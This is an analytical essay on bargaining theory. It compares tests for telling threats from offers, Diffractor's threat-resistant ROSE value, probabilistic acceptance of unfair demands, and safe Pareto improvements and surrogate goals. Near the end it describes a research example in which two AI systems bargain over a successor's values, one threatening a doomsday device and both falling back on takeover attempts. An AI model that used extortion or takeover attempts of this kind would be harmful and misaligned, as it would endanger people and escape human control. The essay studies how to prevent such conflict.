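The absence test is also a choice of baseline. Like Gauthier's comparison, it measures Ada's payoff against the 4 she would get if Ben didn't exist, and it has the same problem with helpful neighbours. Suppose Ben plants forests that Ada likes and would switch to another hobby if she refused his terms. The deal gives her about 6, which is more than she would get without him, so on this test he is making an offer. An old friend's blackmail would also count as an offer if the friendship had been good enough.

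Under the motive test, we ask what Ben would do if he couldn't influence Ada, which is the stand-alone baseline. *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests nearly the same definition, that the default could be what an agent would have done if it were just maximising its own utility. The test isn't viciously circular, because the question about Ben's motives is more precise than a question about "the default", and we can often answer it without deciding who is entitled to what. But anyone who rejects the stand-alone baseline has no reason to accept the test.

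The refusal test comes closest to being independent, because it compares two of the target's policies instead of measuring from a fixed point. But to use it, we have to predict what the proposer would do when facing a target who never responds. In the simplest cases, that prediction is the stand-alone baseline. The test also assumes that the proposer adapts to the target's policy while the target's policy stays fixed. Ben could insist that his policy is the fixed one, and then Ada would do worse by refusing.

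It is also unclear what the target refuses. Suppose a seller would accept $5 for something a buyer values at $10, but asks $9. A buyer known never to pay more than $6 would do better than one who pays $9, so an ordinary price would count as a threat. We could avoid this by imagining that the buyer refuses to deal with the seller at all, since the buyer would then lose by refusing. But if Ada refuses to deal with Ben at all, she gets 4, which is less than the 5 she gets from the deal without transfers, so his use of Harm would count as an offer. If she refuses only terms that depend on Harm, she gets 6, and it counts as a threat. But we can only ask the question that way if we have already picked out Harm as the part that doesn't belong.

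Self-defence creates the same difficulty. People will generally scream and kick if someone grabs their purse. A thief would do better if he were known never to be deterred by this, so the screaming is a threat under the refusal test. It may also be a threat under the motive test, if nobody would bother to scream at a thief who couldn't be deterred or caught. Yet it seems wrong to put the owner in the same category as the gang. The natural explanation is that she owns the purse, but ownership is not part of any of the tests.

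### Policies instead of proposals

Ada and Ben make no proposals, so Ada has none to classify as a threat or an offer, but we can still apply the tests to policies. Ben's policy specifies what he does if Ada does her part and what he does if she doesn't. If she doesn't, it may have him choose Harm, even though he never announces this.

*The Blackmail Equation* models blackmail with an example based on an idea from the decision theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. A baron has had an affair with a countess, and each would lose 100 if it became public. She can pay him 10 or not, and he chooses a policy for whether to reveal the affair if she pays and if she doesn't. The table shows the result of each policy if the countess takes it as fixed and does what is best for her.

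| Baron's policy | Countess | Baron's payoff | Countess's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent whatever she does | Doesn't pay | 0 | 0 |
| Reveals whatever she does | Doesn't pay | −100 | −100 |
| Reveals only if she pays | Doesn't pay | 0 | 0 |
| Reveals only if she doesn't pay | Pays | 10 | −10 |

The baron picks the last policy. He never has to reveal the affair, so he would pick the same policy even if revealing it were a thousand times worse for him. This result depends on the countess taking his policy as fixed while he works out her reaction to it. They can't both be in the baron's position. If he took it as fixed that she never pays, he would choose a policy of staying silent when she doesn't pay, and both would get 0. His policy is therefore a threat under the refusal test. It is also a threat under the motive test, because he would gain nothing by revealing the affair if she couldn't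 respond.

The results for Harm depend on why it is in Ben's policy. Suppose value transfers one for one, and consider three versions of Ben. The first gets 3 from Harm and falls back on it only to improve his terms. The second gets 4.01 from Harm and always has. The third also gets 4.01, but he acquired his taste for Harm because having it would improve his terms.

| Why Ben falls back on Harm | Ada's deal | Refusal test | Absence test | Motive test |
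|---|---|---|---|---|
| To improve his terms | 3.5 | Threat | Threat | Threat |
| He has always liked it | about 3 | Offer | Threat | Offer |
| He came to like it to improve his terms | about 3 | Depends on when | Threat | Depends on when |

A Ben who has always liked Harm will choose it if Ada refuses, so being known to refuse makes her worse off. The same is true of a Ben who acquired the taste, once he has it. But if he could have foreseen her refusal, he would never have acquired it, and she would have been better off. The absence test counts all three as threats because each leaves Ada with less than 4. If the agents couldn't transfer value, even the Bens who like Harm would leave her with about 5, and the test would count all three as offers.

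The two Bens who like Harm now behave identically, so an agent who knows only their present preferences can't tell them apart. Similarly, a driver should swerve for a boulder that has rolled down a hill, but if people push boulders into the road because drivers swerve, the driver has some reason to be known for not swerving. The driver can't tell the two kinds of boulder apart from the car. A very good predictor might work out how Ben came to like Harm. An agent in ECL, who knows only how people like Ben tend to reason, would have to rely on how common each kind of Ben is.

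However, she may not need to decide whether any particular Ben is threatening her. As with the Bens who would choose Harm regardless, her best policy depends on how many Bens her refusal would deter. If fewer than three eighths have always liked Harm and the rest would come to like it only to get better terms, she does better by being known to refuse. She still has to estimate how Bens respond to her policy, which is hard.

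*Factors of extortion scenarios* also suggests applying the distinction to whole policies by asking whether a practice helps or harms the average agent compared with a world without it. The paper proposes this as a possible explanation for why people accept retaliation, which can keep others cooperative, but condemn extortion. A law that punishes people for not rescuing others is technically extortion if an egoist wouldn't help by default, yet most people gain from having it.

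By this standard, falling back on Harm is a bad practice. Successful deals produce a total of 12 whichever fallback Ben uses, so Harm only changes how that total is divided. When a deal fails, Ada and Ben have a total of 8 if both choose Own, but only 1 if Ben chooses Harm. An agent equally likely to be Ada or Ben would lose an average of 3.5 from Harm whenever a deal fails, and gain nothing on average when one succeeds. *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that an agent might never extort anyone if it reasons as though equally likely to be in either position and its choices are strongly enough correlated with those of others. As with Armstrong's appeal to ignorance, this argument has less force for Ben, who already knows that he is the one with Harm.

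### Property, boundaries and a default everyone knows

Outside philosophy, people usually set the default with rules about who owns what. A photographer who charges a couple to withhold a picture of their private affairs is extorting them if photographers are liable for such pictures, but selling them a service if couples are responsible for avoiding cameras. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* describes Locke's condition on taking land as a baseline of this kind for judging whether a system of enforced property is acceptable.

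One proposal is to assign rights to match the outcome people would reach by negotiating, which spares them the negotiation. This is attractive for agents who can't negotiate at all, but it doesn't identify how Ada and Ben would split the 12 unless we already know how they would bargain. People also misjudge what a negotiation would produce. Before the missile crisis, it wasn't obvious that talks would end with no missiles in Cuba, given the American missiles in Turkey.

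Andrew Critch has argued, in a series of forum posts, that bargaining theory lacks a concept of boundaries, by which he means layers such as cell membranes, fences and national borders that separate a living system from its surroundings. A default in which nobody crosses anyone else's boundary could serve as a disagreement point. It would deal with several of the cases above, since the gang that burns down a shop and the thief who grabs a purse both cross a boundary, while passengers who stay off the bus are only keeping their own money. In Chicken, the road belongs to neither driver, so we would still need a rule about who has the right of way.

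Boundaries don't rule out Harm, though, because Ben does it entirely in his own region. Ada loses 6 because she cares about what happens there. A rule that everyone may do as they like within their own borders permits both Own and Harm, so Ada's fallback could be either 4 or −2. More generally, ECL works only if agents care about places they can't reach, so the harm they can do to each other will usually take place inside the borders of the agent who does it.

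If we extended Ada's boundary to cover everything she cares about, she would have a claim over Ben's whole region. Hubin and Lambeth raise a similar objection to Gauthier. If utility includes preferences about things outside one's own experience, people with unusual enough desires could weaken other people's claims to their own bodies. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Michael Gorr, who measured threats from the recipient's preferences, accepted a consequence of this sort. If Jones strongly disapproves of Smith's watching television, and Smith proposes to stop for a fee, Gorr would call that coercion. To distinguish Smith from a Ben who chooses Harm for its effect on Ada, we have to ask why each of them acts as he does, which is the motive test again.

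Armstrong thinks a known default matters more than exactly the right one, because people can adjust their expectations and behaviour once they know it. Couples who know that photographers may publish anything they see in the street can meet indoors, and photographers who know they are liable can stay away from hotels. Either rule avoids a dispute in which both sides feel cheated. A known default helps even more when agents get only one chance to choose matching actions, because any baseline they shared would at least give them a single deal to aim at.

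But a shared default isn't enough, because Ada has reason to take part only if the deal is better for her than refusing. If Ben would go back to Own when she refuses, the deal measured from the threat point is no better for her than refusing. The adjustments that Armstrong mentions can also be harmful, since agents who know that the default includes whatever harm they would do can adjust by becoming more harmful.

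Distant agents also can't announce a default or learn one from custom, so they share one only if they would all arrive at it separately. *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”* suggests that in everyday life the Schelling point is "do nothing", because most people don't interact with most others, but that it changes to rescuing when a child is drowning and everyone expects a rescue. Although agents in separate regions interact even less, "do nothing" doesn't carry over directly to them, because Ben always does something in his own region. The closest equivalents are that he doesn't exist or that he pursues his own values without regard to Ada, and these give the same default only if his ordinary behaviour doesn't affect her.

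## Bargaining rules built to ignore threats

To decide whether Harm is a threat, Ada has to know why Ben would choose it. She could avoid the question by using a rule for sharing gains whose result doesn't change when an agent finds a new way to hurt the other. Diffractor, who objected that the CoCo value rewards people for inventing new ways to hurt each other, has twice tried to design such a rule.

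### A fallback that nobody wants to leave

*Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* traces the influence of threats to the axiom that having more options never makes a player worse off. A sensible opponent would concede a lot to a player whose only action was the one that hurt the opponent most. Under the axiom, a player who has other options as well must get at least as much. Diffractor accepts conceding to someone whom chance has locked into a harmful act, but sees no reason to concede as much to someone who could do something else.

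The proposed remedy keeps the even split of gains but makes the fallback a correlated equilibrium. In a correlated equilibrium, a device draws a joint plan at random and tells each agent only its own part, and neither agent, knowing its part, can do better by deviating while the other follows the plan. In Chicken, for example, a coin toss can decide which driver swerves and which goes straight. If talks fail, each agent then does best by following its part of the fallback if the other does too.

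For Ada and Ben, this is the stand-alone baseline again. Each does better with Own than with any other action, whatever the other does, so they would ignore a device that told them to do anything else. The same holds whenever utilities are additively separable and each agent has a single favourite action. Under this proposal too, therefore, a tiny change in Ben's tastes can halve Ada's share.

When the agents' actions interact, correlated equilibria differ from the stand-alone baseline, but there are usually many of them. If Ada and Ben each want a book to survive, one equilibrium has Ada copy it and another has Ben copy it. Tossing a coin to choose between these gives each agent 5.5 and is also an equilibrium, as is choosing with any other odds. All these plans produce the largest total, so choosing one as the fallback decides the whole division. Diffractor has no principled way to pick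 one. With more than two agents, it is also unclear what a group could expect if it failed to agree with the others, who might act together or separately.

### The ROSE value when only one agent acts

Diffractor's later proposal, the ROSE value, starts from a requirement called threat resistance instead of a fallback. Suppose every agent gets buttons that destroy some of another agent's payoff, and can press them alongside any other action without reducing its own payoff. A rule is threat-resistant if everyone's payoff stays the same however much the buttons can destroy, even if one agent's buttons are powerful and another's do nothing.

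The simplest case has one agent who acts and another who can only pay. We can get it from the running example by looking at Ben's region alone. Own gives Ada 0 and Ben 4, Share gives each of them 3, and Harm gives Ada −6 and Ben 3. If *U*₁ is Ada's payoff and *U*₂ is Ben's, the ROSE value gives

Ada: max(*U*₁ + *U*₂) − max *U*₂ = 6 − 4 = 2

Ben: max *U*₂ = 4.

Ben gets what he would have if he acted only in his own interest, and Ada gets the rest of the largest possible total. In effect, she gives him 1 in return for choosing Share. An equal split of the gain over Own would give Ada 1 and Ben 5, and the CoCo value would give her −1.5 and him 7.5.

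Diffractor proves that in this one-sided case only the ROSE value satisfies five axioms.

- Neither agent gets less than its security level.
- The rule is threat-resistant.
- Adding an action that merely duplicates what an agent can already do changes nothing.
- The payoffs add up to the largest possible total.
- Ben never loses by having more actions.

The last axiom fails in Chicken, but in the one-sided case Ada can only pay, so Ben's extra options don't give her a way to exploit him.

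The proof begins with an invented game. Ben can choose Share, or he can press a button that gives Ada 2 and himself 4. Ada gets at least 2 whatever he does, Ben can guarantee himself 4, and the total can't exceed 6. The result must therefore be (2, 4) under the first axiom.

If Ben can also destroy any amount of Ada's payoff or his own without any other loss to himself, threat-resistance keeps the result at (2, 4). He can then reproduce the payoffs of his two missing actions, Own and Harm. Pressing the special button and destroying 2 of Ada's payoff is equivalent to Own, while pressing it and destroying 8 of Ada's payoff and 1 of his own is equivalent to Harm. Adding Own and Harm to the game therefore gives him no new options, so the result stays at (2, 4).

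The final step removes the special button and the power to destroy, which leaves the original game. Ben has lost options, so he can't get more than 4, but he can still guarantee himself 4 by choosing Own. He therefore gets exactly 4, and because the payoffs must add up to 6, Ada gets 2.

### Two agents who both act

When both agents can act, Diffractor has them take turns going first. Without a set order, two agents playing Chicken who each dismiss the other's resistance as a threat will both go straight and crash.

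The ROSE (random-order surplus extraction) value is the average of two results, one where Ada goes first and one where Ben does. When Ada goes first, she commits to an action and expects Ben to respond with whatever is best for him. She offers him just enough to choose the response that maximises the total instead, and she keeps the rest. She picks the action that lets her keep the most. Ben then promises her exactly that amount if she joins him in the outcome with the largest total, and he keeps what is left over.

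If *S* is the largest total, and *e*₁ and *e*₂ are the most that Ada and Ben can extract, Ada gets (*S* + *e*₁ − *e*₂)/2 and Ben gets (*S* − *e*₁ + *e*₂)/2. This is the split formula with extractions in place of fallbacks. The table shows both amounts for the running example.

| Commitment | Largest total that can follow | Best the other could get alone | Extracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada: Own | 10 | 4 | 6 |
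| Ada: Share | 12 | 7 | 5 |
| Ben: Own | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Ben: Share | 12 | 7 | 5 |
| Ben: Harm | 3 | −2 | 5 |

Each can extract 6, so they get 6 each. If Ben committed to Harm instead of Own, the best Ada could get alone would fall by 6, but the total would fall by 7. He would then extract 5, which is 1 less, because Harm lowers his own payoff by 1. If Harm hurt Ada ten times as much, the total and the best Ada could get alone would fall by the same additional amount, so he would still extract 5.

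That cancellation happens whenever utilities are additively separable, because an agent's effect on the other appears in both the total and the other's best alternative. Ada's payoff is then the most she can produce for herself, plus the largest total Ben's region can produce, minus the most Ben can produce for himself, which is 4 + 6 − 4 = 6, whoever goes first. The deal amounts to two one-sided deals, in which Ada compensates Ben for a share in his region and he compensates her for a share in hers.

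Ada and Ben can each work this out from the table of payoffs. They don't need to predict what the other would do without a deal, which was the difficulty with the stand-alone baseline. The next table compares the results with those from two earlier baselines. It assumes that value transfers one for one and lists Ada's payoff first.

| Case | Stand-alone baseline | Threat point | ROSE value |
|---|---|---|---|
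| Original example | 6, 6 | 3.5, 8.5 | 6, 6 |
| Harm worth 4.01 to Ben | about 3, 9 | about 3, 9 | 5.99, 6.01 |
| Harm worth 5 to Ben | 2.5, 9.5 | 2.5, 9.5 | 5, 7 |
| Ben's Own also gives Ada 2 | 7, 5 | 3.5, 8.5 | 6, 6 |
| Ben's Own also gives Ada 3 | 8, 5 | 4, 9 | 7, 6 |

When Harm is worth 5 to Ben, he gains 1 from having it, because Ada has to compensate him for giving up something he prefers to Own by that amount. The damage to her doesn't affect the compensation. If Ben learned to like Harm slightly more than Own, he would gain 0.01 from his new taste, instead of the 3 he would gain under the stand-alone baseline. The device that costs 1 and lowers the other agent's fallback by 6 would be a waste of money, so neither would build one.

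The last two rows concern the forests that Ada likes. She would get 6 or 7 without a deal, and the ROSE value gives her the same. For two agents with additively separable utilities, the ROSE value never gives either agent less than it would get if both pursued their own values. An agent's favourite action can't produce more in total than the best action in its region, so the other agent's share always covers any benefit it would have received from that favourite action anyway. The ROSE value also changes smoothly with tastes, and neither version of the stand-alone baseline had both properties.

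### More than two agents

Diffractor's first extension to larger groups calculated what each possible team could get against everyone else, then paid each agent its average contribution to the teams it might join. This rule could leave an agent below its security level, the payoff it can guarantee itself. In one example, a shared house contains a bomb, a player that wants to explode and loses 1 if it doesn't, so a dollar is enough to stop it from exploding. The bomb can guarantee itself 0 by exploding, but the rule gives it close to −1 because any team it joins takes over the duty of paying it. The final version puts the agents in a random order, has each extract what it can given that order, and averages the results over all orders, which gives every agent at least its security level.

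Treutlein suggests that the ROSE value may help with choosing a disagreement point in evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) and with keeping deals stable when some agents could leave together. He doesn't apply it himself. When he announced his report on modeling ECL, he said that he did most of the work in 2018 and that it doesn't cover newer ideas such as this one.

His two examples of unstable deals make a good test if we assume that value transfers one for one. In the example where player 3 has little to offer, the ROSE value gives each player 5, which is as much as players 1 and 2 could get by leaving. This deal is therefore stable, unlike the one Nash's solution gives.

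The ROSE value does less well in the example where players 1 and 2 share a goal. Player 1's region can produce 12. Player 1 gets 5 of this, the most it can produce for itself, and the average over the six orders gives 2.5 to player 2 and 4.5 to player 3. Player 2's region works the same way, and player 3 produces 5 for itself. The totals are 7.5 each for players 1 and 2 and 14 for player 3. Players 1 and 2 could get 8 each without player 3, so they would still leave. Player 3 also gets less than the 15 it would have if everyone pursued their own goals. So the guarantee that the ROSE value matches the stand-alone payoffs holds for two agents but not for three.

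### What the ROSE value doesn't solve

The rule pays people for the cost of helping and almost nothing more. A reader of Diffractor's proposal gave the example of a baker who has already baked a loaf and can either hand it to a customer or throw it away. Throwing it away is worth nothing to the baker, so the customer owes about a cent. The baker could instead agree on a price before buying the ingredients. If they cost $1, the customer would pay $1.01, or $2.02 if there was only an even chance that the customer would want the bread.

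The same thing happens to Ben if his Share gives Ada 13 instead of 3. The largest total rises from 12 to 22, and the ROSE value gives Ada 16 and Ben 6, whereas the stand-alone baseline would give them 11 each. Ben gains nothing from being able to do more for Ada, so the rule gives him no reason to acquire ways of either helping or hurting her. This seems a serious drawback for ECL, which depends on agents who can do a lot for each other.

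The rule also resists only some threats. A button that destroys part of Ada's payoff whatever she does lowers the total and her alternatives equally. A conditional threat lowers her payoff only if she does something Ben dislikes, so her alternatives get worse while the total stays the same. Conditional threats are possible even with additively separable utilities, where Harm costs Ada 6 whether she shares or not, because agents who can predict each other can base their actions on those predictions.

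Suppose Ben's policy is to choose Harm if Ada chooses Own, and Own if she shares. She would get −2 from Own and 3 from sharing, so she would share. Committing to this policy lets Ben extract 7 instead of 6. If Ada can also make her action depend on his, the most she can extract is about 6.67, because he can always get 4 by choosing Own. The split is then about 5.83 for Ada and 6.17 for Ben. Conditional threats do help, but here Ben gains 0.17 from Harm, compared with 2.5 in Nash's threat game.

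Diffractor later reported a different rule that provably handles conditional threats, after an earlier candidate failed to, but said the new rule still needed a lot of work. The case for the ROSE value is also incomplete when both agents can act. Diffractor has an argument, modelled on the proof for the one-sided case, that the ROSE value is the only acceptable rule for two players, but finds some of the axioms not obvious enough to be fully satisfying.

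For agents who can't transfer value, the method takes a point on the Pareto frontier and uses the slope there as an exchange rate between the agents' utilities. It then calculates the ROSE value at that rate and converts the result back. The point is a solution if the result is the same point. There may be several solutions, but Diffractor hasn't proved that one always exists.

The running example has three solutions. The first is (6, 6), at an exchange rate of one for one. The second is (4, 6.67), where Ada always shares and Ben shares a third of the time. If we count each of Ben's units as 3, to match the slope of the frontier there, the largest total is 24, and Ada can extract 4 and Ben 20. Those are the amounts they get, and Ben's 20 converts back to 6.67. The third solution is the mirror image, (6.67, 4). Ada gains nothing over the stand-alone outcome at (4, 6.67), and neither does Ben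 at (6.67, 4).

If each agent aimed at the solution it liked best, both would share a third of the time and get 4.67 instead of 6. Symmetry makes (6, 6) the obvious choice here, but agents in unequal positions wouldn't have that cue. Diffractor suggests that the players hold another round of bargaining over which solution to choose, and more rounds if that round also has several solutions. Each round should leave less to argue about, though Diffractor hasn't proved this. Agents without contact would all have to imagine the same sequence of rounds.

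When agents can't transfer value and treat their situation as a bargaining problem with a given disagreement point, the rule uses that point only to limit how much each can ask for. With Ben's fallback at 3, (6, 6) remains a solution whether Ada's fallback is −2 or −20. Nash's solution, by contrast, moves to (3, 7), the best point on the frontier for Ben, once her fallback drops to −9. If value does transfer one for one without limit, the ROSE value gives the same result as the ordinary split formula, and a worse fallback lowers Ada's payoff just as much as under that formula. The rule therefore resists threats only if the agents apply it to their actual options, because it can't undo a threat already built into the disagreement point.

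### Accepting unfair terms some of the time

Another remedy keeps the division rule but makes unfair demands unprofitable. The forum post *how to give in to threats without incentivizing them* takes it from Yudkowsky and illustrates it with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split of $10 and the other accepts it or leaves both with nothing. Suppose you think $5 each is fair and the other player offers you $4. Always accepting gives them a reason to offer $4, while always refusing leaves you with nothing even when the offer is an honest mistake. If you accept with a probability just below five sixths, the other player expects slightly less than $5 from offering $4, and you still usually get $4.

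In general, you accept with a probability just below

(the other's fair payoff − its payoff if you refuse) / (the other's demand − its payoff if you refuse).

Occasional refusal is enough to make a threat unprofitable when refusal does the other side great harm. In one version of Chicken, each driver gets −100 in a crash, a driver who goes straight while the other swerves gets 5, and the fair payoff is 2. A driver facing someone committed to going straight can swerve 97% of the time and still hold that person's expected payoff to 1.85, which is below the fair payoff.

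Suppose Ada thinks 6 each is fair, and Ben demands 8.5 with Harm as his fallback. Ben gets 3 if she refuses, so she should accept with a probability just below (6 − 3)/(8.5 − 3), or about 55%, which leaves him expecting slightly less than 6. She then expects about 1 from him, compared with −2 if she always refuses. This policy beats always giving in as long as fewer than 50% of Bens would choose Harm regardless, whereas always refusing does so only if fewer than 31% would.

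The method needs an idea of what is fair, so it can't supply a baseline. It tolerates some disagreement about fairness, but the agents lose part of what they could have gained. Suppose both would fall back on Own, and Ada thinks Ben's fair share is 6.5 while he sincerely believes it is 7.5. She accepts his terms about 71% of the time, and on average they lose roughly 1.1 of the 4 units they could have gained.

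Readers of the post raised several problems. If the other player can make a better offer after a refusal, that player does better by starting very low and working up, since each offer has some chance of being accepted. This doesn't affect Ada and Ben, who have only one choice to make. Another reader pointed out that the method doesn't settle whether the threatener should adapt to the target's policy or the target to the threatener's. The recommended probabilities also don't follow from any formal theory, and one reader recalled Yudkowsky calling this an open problem.

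The author says the post is mostly about AI systems and agents in a larger universe, so it is meant for cases like this one. Its approach could work without contact if Ada can predict Ben's demand and payoffs, and he can predict how often she will accept. An agent in ECL usually can't make these predictions. The post's advice to someone who knows nothing about the other's payoffs is simply not to give in, which takes Ada back to outright refusal.

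### Making failure less costly

A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how the parties bargain that leaves all of them better off, whatever strategies they started with. It isn't meant to change the terms of a deal. The parties make the same demands as before, but a failure to agree does less damage. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing catastrophic conflict between powerful AI systems, made safe Pareto improvements the subject of a 2026 research agenda.

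In one of the agenda's examples, two AI systems negotiate over the values of a successor. One demands half the influence, while the other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if refused. They could keep these demands and agree that, if the demands clash, each will attempt a takeover without doomsday devices. They could also simulate the war and honour its result.

For Ada and Ben, the equivalent would be to bargain as if Ben's fallback were Harm but have him choose Own if they don't agree. Ada would still get only 3.5 from a deal. A failed deal would leave them with (4, 4) instead of (−2, 3). This helps if deals sometimes fail, but it doesn't make the division fairer. The arrangement also works only if Ada keeps making the same concessions as when Harm was a real possibility.

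The agenda describes a result by DiGiovanni and colleagues that, under certain assumptions, guarantees each side at least what it would get by giving in completely, even when their demands are incompatible. Suppose Ada demands 6 and Ben demands 9, which is 3 more than they can produce. Giving in would leave Ada with 3 and Ben with 6, so they are guaranteed at least (3, 6) instead of the (−2, 3) that Harm would bring. Because Ben's guarantee is no better than accepting Ada's terms, he has no reason to raise his demand just to reach it.

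Agents can also deflect threats by adopting a surrogate goal, a new and harmless thing to care about. Baumann, in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, suggests an aversion to platinum spheres exactly 42.82 cm across. Such spheres hardly ever occur naturally, so the aversion wouldn't interfere with anything else the agent wants. If Ada gives in to threats to make spheres as readily as to threats of Harm, and spheres are easier for Ben to produce than Harm, he will threaten to make spheres. If he carries out the threat, none of her original goals suffer.

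An agent might avoid these arrangements for fear that the other side will demand more once conflict is less harmful. The agenda proposes that each side take part only if the other's demands are the same as they would have been without the arrangement. In the model behind DiGiovanni and colleagues' result, agents check this by verifying how the other's commitments would have responded to different commitments. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo “equilibrium”* likewise describes bargaining as agents credibly reporting their demands and fallback policies to each other, through information channels that an agent can open or close.

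Ada and Ben have no such channels. If each could predict the other in detail, those predictions might replace the channels. Agents who rely only on similarity can't check whether anyone has changed their demands. A surrogate goal is even harder for them to use, because its content is arbitrary by design. Ben can't guess that he should threaten to make platinum spheres of that exact size. Strangers could more easily arrive separately at a rule such as "choose Own instead of Harm if there is no deal". But if Ada expects Ben to follow that rule, she has no reason to accept anything below 4.
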